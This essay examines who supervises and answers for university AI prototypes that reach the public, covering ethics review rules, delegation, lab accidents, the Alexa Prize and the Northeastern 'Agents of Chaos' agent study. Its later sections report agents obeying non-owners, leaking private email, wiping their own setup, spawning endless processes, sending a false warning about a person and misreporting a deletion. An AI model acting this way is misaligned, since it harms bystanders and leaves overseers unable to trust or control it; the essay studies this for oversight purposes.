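# Supervision and ethics review of university AI prototypes that interact with people

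## How university AI groups work and who reviews them

University research groups build AI systems to study questions such as whether a chatbot can tutor a pupil or how a language model behaves when it has its own mailbox. A system like this is a research prototype if nobody yet offers it as a finished product or service. Many prototypes never interact with anyone outside the group, but some talk or write to outsiders or act in ways that affect them. The university then has to establish who in the group is accountable for the system, what a supervisor can delegate to a student, and what ethics or safety review the institution must provide once members of the public are involved.

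### The people in a group

A group forms around a principal investigator, the researcher whom the university and the funder hold responsible for a project. The principal investigator is usually a faculty member and often also the supervisor, who directs the work of a student or postdoctoral researcher. Postdoctoral researchers ("postdocs") have a doctorate and usually a fixed-term post. Doctoral students stay for several years, while master's students sometimes stay for a single project. The University of Maryland's *Meet the Team* page for one AI project lists five principal investigators, one assistant research scientist, one postdoc and seven graduate students. The list does not show which of the five principal investigators is responsible for a given piece of software.

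Students and postdocs usually write the code and tend to run what they wrote. A prototype's operator is the person who sets it up, runs it day to day and can change or stop it. How closely anyone senior watches the operator depends partly on how many people are in the group. *Large language models are not the problem* (2026), an essay on doctoral training, argues that a principal investigator with a large grant has a strong incentive to recruit many students, since more students mean more papers and citations at the next funding review. The essay draws on one scientist's experience, but its argument is consistent with postdocs taking on supervision. In *A national study of postdoctoral research fellows in South Africa* (2025), 54% of respondents had contributed to the formal supervision of master's students in the post they held in 2022, and 30% to that of doctoral students. Of the postdocs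 who helped to supervise doctoral students, 28% never received formal acknowledgement for it. The survey was not about AI groups, but a university's record of a student's supervisor may likewise not name the person who gives the daily guidance.

Groups also work with people from outside their university. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model and take actions over many steps, such as sending email or running programs. Of the paper's 38 authors, 17 are at Northeastern University, 13 are at other institutions and 8 are independent researchers. Independent researchers normally have no ethics committee, so any review of their part in a study has to come from a partner's university. The paper names a human "owner" for each agent, who does the operator's job. The owner configured the agent, controls the machine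 it runs on and can withdraw its permissions.

Some authors now count AI as part of the team. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) proposes a partnership between a doctoral student, a supervisor and AI agents, in which the student must still understand and defend the work.

### How a prototype reaches people

The most orderly way for a prototype to reach people is through a study with recruited volunteers. The group advertises for participants, who each use the system for a set time in a laboratory or online, so the group knows who is using it. The prototype may be the thing under study or a tool for running the study. The University of Wisconsin-La Crosse's *IRB Tipsheet* for researchers gives an example of each: an experiment on how people interact with a chatbot, and an AI tool that answers participants' questions about the procedure.

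When a group puts a system on a public web page, often to accompany a paper, the group usually does not know who is using it. Anyone who finds the link can type to the system, possibly including children or people in distress, and the server may keep what they write.

The operator of a platform bot gives it an account on a forum or chat service, where it posts and replies among users who came for their own reasons and may not realize they are dealing with software. The platform's owner has its own rules about such bots, which a university does not control.

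An agent with an email account can reach the most people, because it can write to anyone whose address it finds. At the end of setup, Shapira and colleagues gave their agents only the names of other lab members and told the agents to send each a greeting. Some agents failed to find the right address, and the team corrected them over Discord, the chat service the operators used for most of their instructions.

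One prototype can take several of these routes within days. The *Agents of Chaos* project recruited twenty AI researchers to probe its agents for two weeks, on private chat servers and machines isolated from personal computers. But the agents had working email accounts, and some of the people who sent them requests had no tie to the lab. When one operator asked an agent to summarize the previous day and post about it, the agent published a long account on Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents. The team then learned from acquaintances outside the lab that another agent had put the team's agent on a list of "arrests". A study that starts with twenty informed colleagues can therefore come to affect bystanders, whom it does not treat as participants.

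### From training a model to assembling a system

Until the early 2020s, a group that wanted a system that could hold an open-ended conversation usually had to train or adapt a model itself. This took data, computing time and often a grant, and senior people could ask what the system was for when the group sought each of these. A student can now rent access to a commercial model, or download an open one, and connect it to email and chat with free software within days.

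Shapira and colleagues, for example, used existing models rather than training their own. Their agents ran on Claude Opus, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. OpenClaw, an open-source framework, connected each agent's model to messaging, long-term memory, a scheduler and tools for running programs. Each agent's personality and operating instructions were stored in a few text files that both the operator and the agent could edit. Some agents had administrator rights on their machines.

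The team had to install several components by hand and needed a lot of human help to set up email, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. These faults in young software offer little protection, since a patch can remove them. The more lasting difference is who made the parts. A company with no role in the study largely determines the model's behavior, and the operator may contribute only a page of instructions and a set of permissions. A supervisor who wants to know what the system can do has to check the permissions as well as the code.

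### Where ethics committees come from and what they can do

An ethics committee reviews research on people before it begins. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee in Britain. The US system is a response to abuses such as Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study in the United States, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor black men and withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974 the National Research Act created a commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission set out three in *The Belmont Report* (1979): respect for persons, which means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those less able to; beneficence, which means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits; and justice,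 which means distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) states that these principles remain the basis of its regulations. In 1991 HHS and other federal agencies adopted a shared regulation, the Common Rule, and agencies are still joining. AmeriCorps, the federal agency for community service, finalized its adoption with *Protection of Human Subjects* (2024).

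The current version took effect in 2018 and applies to research on people that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a committee needs at least five members. At least one must work mainly in science and one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the university. No member may review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. Members don't have to know about AI, but the committee may invite outside experts, who do not vote.

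A committee can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. If it disapproves the study, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the risks to participants are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, and that the investigators will seek informed consent where the rule requires it. Once the study is running, the committee may observe the research or send someone to do so. It can also suspend or terminate approval if investigators depart from its requirements, under eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. According to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3*, termination is permanent, while a suspension can cover all or part of a study, which may later resume. At that university, the committee's chair or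 vice chair can suspend approval alone in an urgent case, which matters for a prototype that can send hundreds of messages before a committee could meet.

A committee can withdraw its permission, but only someone with access to the machine can switch the system off, and that person is usually the operator.

### Participants, minimal risk and the levels of review

A participant is a person whom a study interacts with or collects information about; US rules use the term "human subject". The HHS text covers investigators "whether professional or student", so a master's project is not exempt merely because a student runs it. The full legal test has more parts, and it can be hard to determine whether a given contact with the public meets it.

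How much review a study gets depends largely on whether it poses more than minimal risk. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is neither more likely nor more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life to use for the comparison. Talking to a chatbot is now ordinary for many adults, so it is easy to argue that a chatbot study is minimal risk. The argument is weaker if the system is meant to change someone's political views or if the person using it is in crisis.

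US rules then provide for three levels.

| Level | Which studies | Who decides | Continuing review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exempt | Those that fall wholly within listed categories, such as many surveys and interviews, ordinary classroom research, and brief harmless tasks with adults who agree beforehand | The university, by its own procedure; in some cases a committee member must check the privacy protections ("limited review") | None by default |
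| Expedited | Minimal-risk studies of types on a list that HHS publishes; minor changes to approved studies | The chair or one or more experienced members, who can approve or demand changes but cannot disapprove | None by default |
| Full | Other studies that the rule covers | A majority of the members present at a meeting that most of the committee attends, including a nonscientist | At least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains |

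The term "exempt" misleads newcomers. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences warns its researchers in *Revised Common Rule to bring welcome changes to exempt status research categories* that an exempt study there still gets some committee oversight.

The level of review a prototype needs can depend on how it reaches people. Suppose a group wants to study short, harmless conversations between adults and a chatbot. If the participants are volunteers who agree in advance, the study may well fit the exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", such as playing an online game, an example given in the HHS text. If the group puts the same chatbot on a public forum without telling anyone, the exemption no longer applies, because the people who reply have not agreed to take part.

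### Amendments

An amendment is a change to an approved study. The committee must approve it before the investigators make it, unless it is needed to remove an immediate hazard to participants. It is usually clear what counts as a change in a drug trial or a questionnaire, but often unclear for an AI prototype. Shapira and colleagues upgraded OpenClaw partway through their two-week study, and the new version partly fixed the problems with scheduled tasks, which let an agent act without a prompt from a person. In a study under committee approval, investigators would have to consider whether such an upgrade was an amendment. The same would apply to switching to another model, and perhaps to an agent editing its own instructions.

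The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* says that changes to the use of AI in a study need approval before the team makes them. Read literally, that could cover a one-line edit to a chatbot's instructions, but a student who adjusts a system every evening will not file a form each time. Federal policy may become less strict. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes a possible revision of the Common Rule with wider exemptions for some low-risk research and more flexible review of trivial ("de minimis") changes to a study's plan. APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026). The statement of priorities does not specify whether a new model version would count as trivial, which an AI group would need to know.

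### The other offices

Several other offices may also review the project. A data protection or privacy office looks at what personal information the system collects and where it goes. This matters for any group that builds on a commercial model, because UW-La Crosse warns that an AI company may by default use what people enter into its tool for training, and that its employees may be able to read those entries. Information security staff look at accounts, permissions and how an outsider could take over the system. The legal office deals with contracts, liability and the terms of the platforms a bot runs on.

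A research integrity office, by contrast, deals with whether research is honest. In US research with Public Health Service funding, misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and a revised federal rule on how institutions handle it has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *ORI Issues New Confidentiality Guidance Under The Revised Research Misconduct Regulations* (2026). An unsafe prototype is not misconduct in this sense, because a group can expose strangers to harm and still report its results honestly.

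These offices mostly learn of a prototype from the group itself, often through the ethics application. Since May 2026, the University of Michigan has asked on that form whether AI interacts with participants or analyzes their data, and whether the tool comes from the university, an outside supplier or the research team. An agent that a student builds from a rented model and open-source code comes from both an outside supplier and the research team. Michigan's committees may then recommend consulting information security. If the student sees the agent as an engineering project and never opens the form, none of this happens unless a supervisor notices.

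## What a supervisor answers for and what a student can be given

Whether a supervisor ought to notice an unreported prototype depends on what "responsible" means, and it has at least three meanings here. A person can be responsible for doing the work, which includes building the system, running it and reading its logs. A person can have the power to stop the system, as the human owner of each Northeastern agent did. And someone has to answer for the result, which means giving the university and anyone the system harmed an account of what happened, repairing the damage where possible and accepting any penalty.

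All of this falls to one person when a researcher works alone, but it is split when a student runs the system and a supervisor signs the form. Suppose a master's student puts a study-advice chatbot on a public web page, and late on a Saturday it starts insulting visitors. The student wrote its instructions and holds the only password. The supervisor signed the ethics application but has never logged in. If the student is asleep, nobody in the group can stop the chatbot before morning, and on Monday the supervisor has to answer for a night of conversations they had no way to end.

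A supervisor can also answer for a result without being at fault. Even if the supervisor checked everything a careful person would check, the visitors would still deserve an explanation from someone with the standing to give one.

### Who may be principal investigator

University rules on human research deal mainly with who is responsible for a study, and they differ on whether a student can be. Indiana University's *Quick guide* states that "Students are not permitted to serve as PI of their own research studies." Every student project that goes to the ethics committee there, including a master's thesis or dissertation, must list as principal investigator (PI) a faculty sponsor who mentors the student or supervises the work. Appalachian State University adopted a similar rule in its *New IRB Submission Guidance* (2024). Students there still write and submit the application, but it then goes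 to a faculty member, who must be the PI.

Brown University lets graduate students take more responsibility for a study than Indiana does. Under its *Human Subjects Research Principal Investigator Eligibility Policy*, each study has one principal investigator, who may delegate some duties but "retains ultimate responsibility for all aspects of the research". A graduate student can hold that position but must name an advisor who "shares the responsibility for the ethical conduct of the research with the student". For an undergraduate's study, the advisor is the principal investigator. If a doctoral student ran the same chatbot study at both universities, a professor would answer for it at Indiana, while at Brown the student would, with a professor sharing the responsibility. Brown's policy leaves open how the two would divide the blame for a complaint.

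Other universities focus on making sure that the faculty member has agreed to be responsible or knows what is happening in the study. At the University of Oregon, the adviser on a student's study must confirm in the university's online system a "willingness to assume Principal Investigator responsibilities". University of Nevada, Reno's *38. Responsibilities* requires the student to keep the principal investigator regularly informed about recruitment, complaints, unexpected problems and possible departures from the approved plan. The student must also make sure that the principal investigator has access to all the study records, which for a chatbot would include the transcripts.

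Brown also requires students to close their active studies before they graduate. This matters more for a prototype than for a questionnaire, because a chatbot can keep talking to people from a rented server after its operator has left.

### Delegation in clinical trials

Clinical trials have more detailed rules about delegating work. The international standard for trials of medicines is good clinical practice, and its current version, E6(R3), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) lets an investigator delegate trial tasks, but the investigator "retains the ultimate responsibility" and should oversee the people who do them. How much oversight they need should depend on the task, the importance of the data and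 the risk to participants. They should be suitably qualified and know the relevant parts of the study plan. The investigator should also make sure someone keeps a record of who they are, called a delegation log.

Under the guideline, the investigator should also have enough time to run the trial safely and know how to use the product under test. Delegating can't fully solve a shortage of time, since overseeing the delegated work takes time too.

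E6(R3) covers trials of medicines, so it applies to a chatbot study only by analogy. But an AI group could easily borrow the log and use it to list who may edit the system's instructions, who reads the transcripts and how often, who may grant the system a new permission, and who can switch it off, including a backup for nights and holidays. If each entry had an end date, the group could see which jobs were left uncovered when a student left. The guideline also calls for written agreements with outside service providers. In an AI project, the closest equivalent is probably the company that rents out the model.

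The log would be less reliable outside a drug trial. A trial's sponsor, often a pharmaceutical company, can monitor and audit the investigator's records, and regulators can inspect them. An AI group usually has no outsider checking its records, so its log could be complete and still be wrong about who does what.

### Should the supervisor answer for everything?

The case for holding a supervisor answerable for everything the group puts before the public has four premises:

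1. Students depend on the supervisor for money and for their degree, so they can't easily refuse a risky plan or report a problem.
2. The supervisor controls the resources that a prototype needs.
3. The institution's permission runs through the supervisor.
4. Whoever decides whether a system reaches the public, and has power over the people who run it, should answer to the public for what it does.

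There is good evidence that many students feel unable to complain. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students and found that about 43% had experienced some form of discrimination or harassment. In around four in ten bullying cases, the student said the supervisor was responsible. Times Higher Education's *No-fault divorces needed when PhD supervision turns toxic* reports that only 28% of those who had experienced bullying or discrimination felt they could raise it without personal repercussions. It also cites a Norwegian survey in which 12% of doctoral candidates were dissatisfied with their supervision, and only about one in ten of these had changed supervisor. These findings are not about unsafe prototypes, but a student who is afraid to report bullying will probably also hesitate to tell the supervisor that the group's chatbot should not launch next week.

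The premise about resources is weaker now that a student can build a prototype on a rented model without a grant. The supervisor still controls the group's money, machines and name, so the argument covers anything the group releases using any of these. It doesn't cover a bot that a student runs at home on a private account, at least until the results appear in one of the group's papers.

Requests for permission clearly go through a faculty member at Indiana and Appalachian State. This is only partly true at Brown, and it isn't true when nobody applies for permission.

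The last premise is a moral claim, and a critic could reply that people should answer only for what they did or knew. The best reason to accept the premise is practical. Outsiders can't see how a group divides its work, and students leave. A person who gets a disturbing email from a group's agent needs a contact who will still be there in two years, and that is usually the supervisor.

The student may understand the system much better than the supervisor does. That is a good reason to give the student the work, and perhaps the day-to-day decisions, but the supervisor still needs to understand the system well enough to judge whether it is ready to interact with strangers. Under Brown's policy, if a study needs skills that the principal investigator lacks, the group must change the study or add qualified faculty as co-investigators. A supervisor who doesn't understand an agent's permissions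 would similarly need a colleague who does, and a small department may not have one.

Doctoral students are also supposed to be independent researchers, or becoming so. For some of them the first two premises hardly apply. A fourth-year student who has an outside fellowship, designed the study and pays for the model isn't just carrying out someone else's plan. For that student, Brown's shared arrangement seems fairer than Indiana's. The student can answer for the design and conduct of the study, and the supervisor for having judged the student ready and for staying in touch. But for a master's student on a one-semester project, the supervisor should answer alone.

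A harder objection is that answering for something you know nothing about is purely nominal. A supervisor who signs without looking gives the public someone to blame but prevents nothing. A defender of the rule can reply that having to answer gives supervisors a reason to look. Whether they do depends on whether they expect anyone to ask and whether they have the time.

### How closely supervisors look

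In Nature's survey, about half of the respondents said their supervisors spent less than one hour a week with them. The share was 61% in the United Kingdom and 60% in Germany, and Nature Portfolio (2025) gives 48% for the United States. In India, 60% had at least an hour. The survey ran in June and July 2025 with self-selected respondents, as the blogger aritang notes in a description of the public dataset, so the figures may not hold for doctoral students in general.

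If a supervisor has an hour for a student whose prototype talks to the public, reading thirty conversations at two minutes each would leave no time for the student's thesis.

Many students seem content with the contact they have, but satisfaction is a poor measure of oversight because some students like being left alone. Wonkhe's *Students are, in the main, satisfied* reports a 2025 British survey in which 89% of postgraduate researchers were satisfied with their supervision and 92% with the amount of contact. In Nature's survey, 69% of students who got less than an hour of contact a week were at least moderately satisfied with their PhD, compared with about 82% of those who got more.

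The main evidence on what supervisors check comes from cases of research misconduct. In *Mentoring and Research Misconduct*, Wright, Titus and Cornelison (2008) examined cases in which the guilty person was a trainee, using the files of the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in research funded by the US Public Health Service. Almost three quarters of the mentors had not reviewed the trainee's source data, and two thirds had set no standards for the research. Brainard (2008) reports in *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* that the study covered 45 trainees whose cases closed between 1990 and 2004. Thirty-three were postdocs, so lack of seniority can't fully explain the misconduct.

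The study has no comparison group, as its authors acknowledged. If three quarters of all mentors never look at source data, the figure doesn't help explain why these trainees cheated. The files are also uneven, because universities compiled them to decide whether a trainee had committed misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (2008) reports that only 18 of 49 investigation committees had begun to ask about the mentor's role. But the mentors were not answering a researcher's questions, so they had less opportunity to make themselves look good. I would not read a precise rate into the results, but they establish that a university can have a named mentor for a trainee while nobody senior looks at the trainee's raw work.

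Brainard also reports that Frederick Grinnell, a cell biologist who founded an ethics program at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, thought spot-checks of data would be expensive and unnecessary. Grinnell talked routinely with the five people in the laboratory about their data and sometimes looked at their notebooks, so anyone inventing results would have had to keep adding to the fiction. This approach is harder with twenty people than with five. It also suits data better than a live system, because the operator may not know what output someone received the night before.

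Surveys of laboratory safety are more relevant, because they deal with physical harm and ask junior and senior people about the same workplaces. The Center for Laboratory Safety at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) commissioned an international survey, to which roughly 2,400 scientists responded. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that 86% of them believed their laboratories were safe, yet just under half had had an injury of some kind. Evans, in *Just how safe is working in a laboratory?*, reports that 94% of the senior researchers thought appropriate safety measures were in place, compared with 69% of the junior ones. About 40% of postdocs and doctoral students said in the survey that people worked alone in the laboratory every day, compared with 26% of professors and other senior staff, The Scientist reported. In Laboratory News' *Are you safe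 in your lab?*, 40% of respondents who had a supervisor said the supervisor did not regularly check how safely they worked.

Supervisors can't count on hearing about accidents either. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites a study in which 25–38% of people involved in an accident or injury did not report it to the principal investigator.

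There is some evidence that checking helps. *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) describes an analysis of US responses to a survey that the UCLA center helped to design, including 991 from academic laboratories. Among junior academic researchers, 72% of those whose principal investigators did not actively support safety had seen or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose principal investigators actively checked on safety. The same people judged the supervisor and counted the injuries, and someone who has seen several accidents may well judge the supervisor more harshly. Some laboratories also do more dangerous work than others, but a twofold difference is still large enough to take seriously.

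### Two laboratory accidents

On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was using a plastic syringe to transfer a chemical that ignites in air. The syringe came apart, and Sangji, who was not wearing a lab coat, died of burns 18 days later. Prosecutors charged Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, with four felony counts of willfully violating state workplace safety standards. They alleged that Harran had failed to provide proper training, to require protective clothing and to run an effective program for preventing injuries. The Los Angeles Times (2018) called the case probably the first US prosecution over an accident in an academic laboratory.

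Harran and UCLA replied that Sangji was a seasoned chemist who had trained for the experiment and chose not to wear protective gear. Sangji died seven months after earning a bachelor's degree. The defense resembles the argument that a capable student can take over responsibility along with the work, but no court ruled on it. In 2014 Harran agreed to 800 hours of community service, a $10,000 payment to a burn center and several summers of teaching in return for deferred prosecution. According to NBC Los Angeles, Harran also accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and acknowledged being the supervisor with "direction, management and control" of Sangji. A judge dismissed the case in September 2018, nine months early and over the prosecutors' objection.

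Prosecutors dropped three felony counts against the University of California in 2012, after its governing board agreed to safety measures and a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. The case rested on workplace law, and Sangji was an employee. Because a stranger harmed by a chatbot would not be an employee, the case shows how prosecutors viewed a supervisor's duties but is not a precedent for AI groups.

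In the second accident, on January 7, 2010, a compound detonated at Texas Tech University, and a fifth-year graduate student lost three fingers and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* that the student and a first-year colleague had made about 10 grams of the compound so that one batch would be enough for all their tests. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams, a hundredth of that amount, but they had told only some students, by word of mouth, and relied on senior students to pass it on. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit.

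The students did not consult the principal investigators before they scaled up, and no written rule required them to. Supervision depended heavily on students asking for advice, so the less experienced person had to recognize when to ask. The group met every week, but mostly to discuss results. About three years earlier, another student had made 30 grams of an explosive after mixing up units. A principal investigator happened to ask about the quantity at a group meeting, and immediately divided the material into safer portions. Nobody reported the episode outside the research groups.

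No one nearby had clear power to stop the work either. The university's safety office inspected laboratories and reported violations but could not close them. Some principal investigators saw the inspections as an attempt to build a case against them, and felt they could not "babysit" their students.

The Chemical Safety Board found failings by the principal investigators, the department and the university's administration. It also criticized the funder, the Department of Homeland Security. The research agreements required advance committee approval for work on human subjects, animals and recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives. After the accident, the university moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who had influence over faculty. The department began to require a safety plan that included faculty oversight of student researchers and independent expert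 review. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) likewise treats safety as the joint work of principal investigators, laboratory researchers and safety staff.

This complicates the argument for holding the supervisor responsible for everything. The Chemical Safety Board did not excuse the principal investigators, but it thought that blaming the people closest to an accident would prevent little. In an AI group, the equivalent of the unwritten limit might be a supervisor's remark that the agent shouldn't write to outsiders. If the limit matters, the group should write it down and, where possible, build it into the agent's permissions. The comparison is imperfect, because a chemist who ignores a safety rule may lose a hand, whereas the person a chatbot hurts is rarely its operator. Operators therefore have less reason to be careful for their own sake, and supervisors have more reason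 to check.

### The Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize let a very large public talk to student-built chatbots while the company kept control of access. Amazon announced the competition in September 2016. University teams built "socialbots" that could chat about topics such as sports and films, and people with Alexa devices tried them by saying "Alexa, let's chat". Fifteen socialbots went public on May 8, 2017. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Amazon, reports that users had spent more than 40,000 hours talking to them by November.

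A faculty adviser had to sign off on each socialbot before the student team submitted it for certification, and Amazon's employees tested the bots before the public did. Amazon then monitored the conversations for offensive replies and could take a bot offline within moments. If a bot gave an offensive reply, Amazon took it offline for at least six hours and notified the team, which could reactivate it after fixing the problem.

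Users heard that they were about to talk to a university's socialbot, but not which university's. If something went wrong, they could complain only to Amazon. In 2017, one customer wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website after a bot said, "Kill your foster parents." An investigation found that the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context, according to Dastin (2018), in *'Kill your foster parents'*. A team from Heriot-Watt University in Scotland found that its bot turned nasty after training on Reddit comments. The team added safeguards, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation to a customer.

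In July 2018, Amazon discovered that a hacker had broken into one of the student bots and compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts, without users' names, of its conversations. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security. Dastin's sources also said that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut a bot down. Amazon called such incidents "quite rare" given the millions of users. Dastin doesn't report that a faculty adviser took action in any of them.

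By the later rounds, Amazon's requirements were detailed. *CASPR* (2021), a paper by one of the teams, describes an obligation to filter sensitive remarks on subjects including medicine, law, religion and violence. The team found that blocking every sentence with a listed word was too strict, so it also had to build a list of exceptions.

Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for 2022–23 made the faculty adviser the university's official representative, and a team without an adviser risked disqualification. The adviser could offer support and advice, but only the students could work on the socialbot. Amazon alone decided whether a bot had caused harm, and would disqualify the bot if it had. Amazon paid each selected team's university a $250,000 grant, meant to cover two full-time students and one month of the adviser's salary in a competition that lasted from November to August.

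An adviser could manage with one month because Amazon supplied the testing, the monitoring and the off switch. Amazon had engineers to do this work and a reason to do it, since it could lose customers. A group that runs a chatbot on its own server has to find people for the same jobs, and one of them should be able to switch it off when the student is asleep.

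## Supervising a system that acts without being asked

A chatbot on a web page does nothing until a visitor types to it, but an AI agent can write to strangers first. It may also run unattended overnight, and in some setups it can rewrite its own instructions. Usually the operator does the work and the supervisor is responsible for it. Agents strain this arrangement because it depends on someone in the group knowing what the system is doing.

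### How an agent starts work on its own

The agents at Northeastern University ran around the clock on OpenClaw, a framework that Shapira and colleagues explain gives an agent two ways to act without a message from a person. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes, to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If nothing does, OpenClaw hides the agent's reply, so the operator sees no sign of the check. At that rate, an agent wakes 16 times in an eight-hour night and could send email each time. A "cron job" is a task that runs at a scheduled time, sometimes outside the agent's main conversation.

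The Northeastern agents could also edit their own instruction files, which OpenClaw loads into the model's context on every turn. Instructions that a supervisor approves on Monday may therefore have changed by Tuesday. An agent's own account of a change is not reliable. One agent announced that it would refuse a certain kind of request in future, but the team couldn't find the new policy in its memory files. The team kept a timeline of every edit that one agent, Ash, made to its files, which is a good way to check for changes.

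In practice, the agents used little of this freedom. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled tasks unless an owner directed them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their operators had told them to act on their own. Getting an agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because it kept replying to messages it had already answered.

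The agents asked for instructions on routine tasks but didn't always ask for help when it mattered. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, devised by their coauthor Reuth Mirsky. A system at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while one at level 3 can also recognize when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The team judged that its agents had a level 2 understanding but took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration.

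At Texas Tech, supervision depended on students recognizing when to ask. An agent adds another step where supervision can fail, because the operator can't consult the supervisor about a problem the agent never flagged.

### How the Northeastern laboratory organized its agents

The project began as a "fun weekend experiment" in Northeastern University's Bau Lab, according to the university's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*. In their acknowledgments, Shapira and colleagues credit Andy Arditi with first exploring OpenClaw, building tools to run agents on isolated machines and encouraging other lab members to play with the new technology. The project grew into the two-week study in February 2026, which involved twenty researchers and six agents.

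Researchers often try out new tools informally, and it would be a shame to require a form for every weekend experiment. But an informal start leaves no obvious moment for a supervisor to approve anything. With a web chatbot, the supervisor can at least review it before launch. For an agent on a private chat server, the nearest equivalent to a launch is when somebody gives it an email account, which at Northeastern happened during setup.

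The group isolated each agent on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server. This was an important precaution, but the setup was otherwise looser than OpenClaw's defaults. The group let the agents run any command and use any tool. It also let many people talk to each agent, which OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against. These choices suited a study meant to find weaknesses, but they gave the operators much more to watch.

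The laboratory's public page, Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, lists Doug and Mira as Andy's assistants, Ash as Chris's and Quinn as Avery's. Ownership of the other two agents is less clear. The page lists Jarvis as an assistant to Daniel, but as part of a test, Shapira and colleagues gave Jarvis a fictional owner called Daniel Varga, with an AI-generated life story. The page names no person for Flux and says it started through a conversation with Ash. Both agents were on Chris's chat server, and an owner once took Flux down, so a real person could evidently stop that agent. But an outsider who got a strange email from Jarvis and looked it up would have found the name of someone who doesn't exist.

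Mira's introduction on the laboratory's page describes the greetings the team had asked for as "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". This is weak evidence, since the agents or their collaborators wrote the introductions, and the page also wrongly presents the agents as having set up email without help. If the introduction is accurate, though, the operator authorized a task without saying how far it should go, which is a common problem with instructions.

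Some agents also posted publicly on Moltbook, where Bau Lab reports they wrote essays together. Ash published a document there that named six of the lab's researchers without their consent. Allowing an agent to post does not mean approving what it writes.

Agents carried out requests from people who had no authority over them and disclosed private email, in one case a list of 124 messages and the full text of nine. One wiped its own local email setup. Others started background processes with no end point. After the two weeks, an agent sent a false warning about a named person to all its email contacts. Researchers had deliberately provoked most of these failures, and the agents also resisted several of their attempts. The study was meant to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do, so one clear case of each is enough.

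The most important finding for supervision is that agents misreported their own work. One agent, Ash, reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. An operator who relies on the agent's daily summary could miss what the supervisor most needs to know.

The paper's ethics statement is about the political and institutional setting of AI risk. It doesn't mention review by an ethics committee, so it is unclear whether one reviewed the study.

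### Who is at fault, and where the supervisor belongs

Shapira and colleagues ask who was to blame when Ash wiped its email setup at the request of someone who wasn't its owner. Their candidates are:

- the person who made the request
- the agent
- the owner, who had not set up access controls
- the developers of the framework, who gave the agent unrestricted power to run commands
- the company that trained the model

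They leave the question open, and note that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently.

The case against the framework's developers looks weak on the paper's own evidence, because the team had changed the default settings to give the agents that power. This moves some of the blame back to the laboratory. The agent can't be responsible in the sense used here, since it can't compensate anyone or accept a penalty, and the paper also uses "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. The model's provider does have influence over what an agent does. In another test, the company behind Kimi K2.5 repeatedly cut off an agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects, giving only "unknown error" as the explanation. But a stranger who gets an unwanted email from a university's agent can hardly expect the model's provider to resolve the problem.

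The list doesn't include a supervisor. The paper comes closest when it asks elsewhere whether responsibility should lie with "the deploying organization". This is probably because everyone on the list did something that helped to cause the event, or failed to configure something, while a supervisor may have had no direct part in it. But the supervisor let this operator run this agent, with these powers, among these people, and should answer for whether that was sensible. The supervisor therefore belongs above the owner in the scheme, and the owner still answers to the supervisor for configuring and monitoring the agent.

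How much supervision matters depends on who gets hurt. When Ash wiped its email setup, it mainly harmed its owner, who responded, "You broke my toy", and reinstalled it. That incident didn't require a supervisor. The six researchers whom Ash named in public had a stronger claim to an explanation from someone senior, and people outside the laboratory would have an even stronger one.

A supervisor is also needed when agents with different owners prompt each other to act. Shapira and colleagues point out that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's and the result affects a person. The owners may be unable to see the whole chain of actions or may have no right to stop each other's agents, and in most groups only the supervisor has authority over both.

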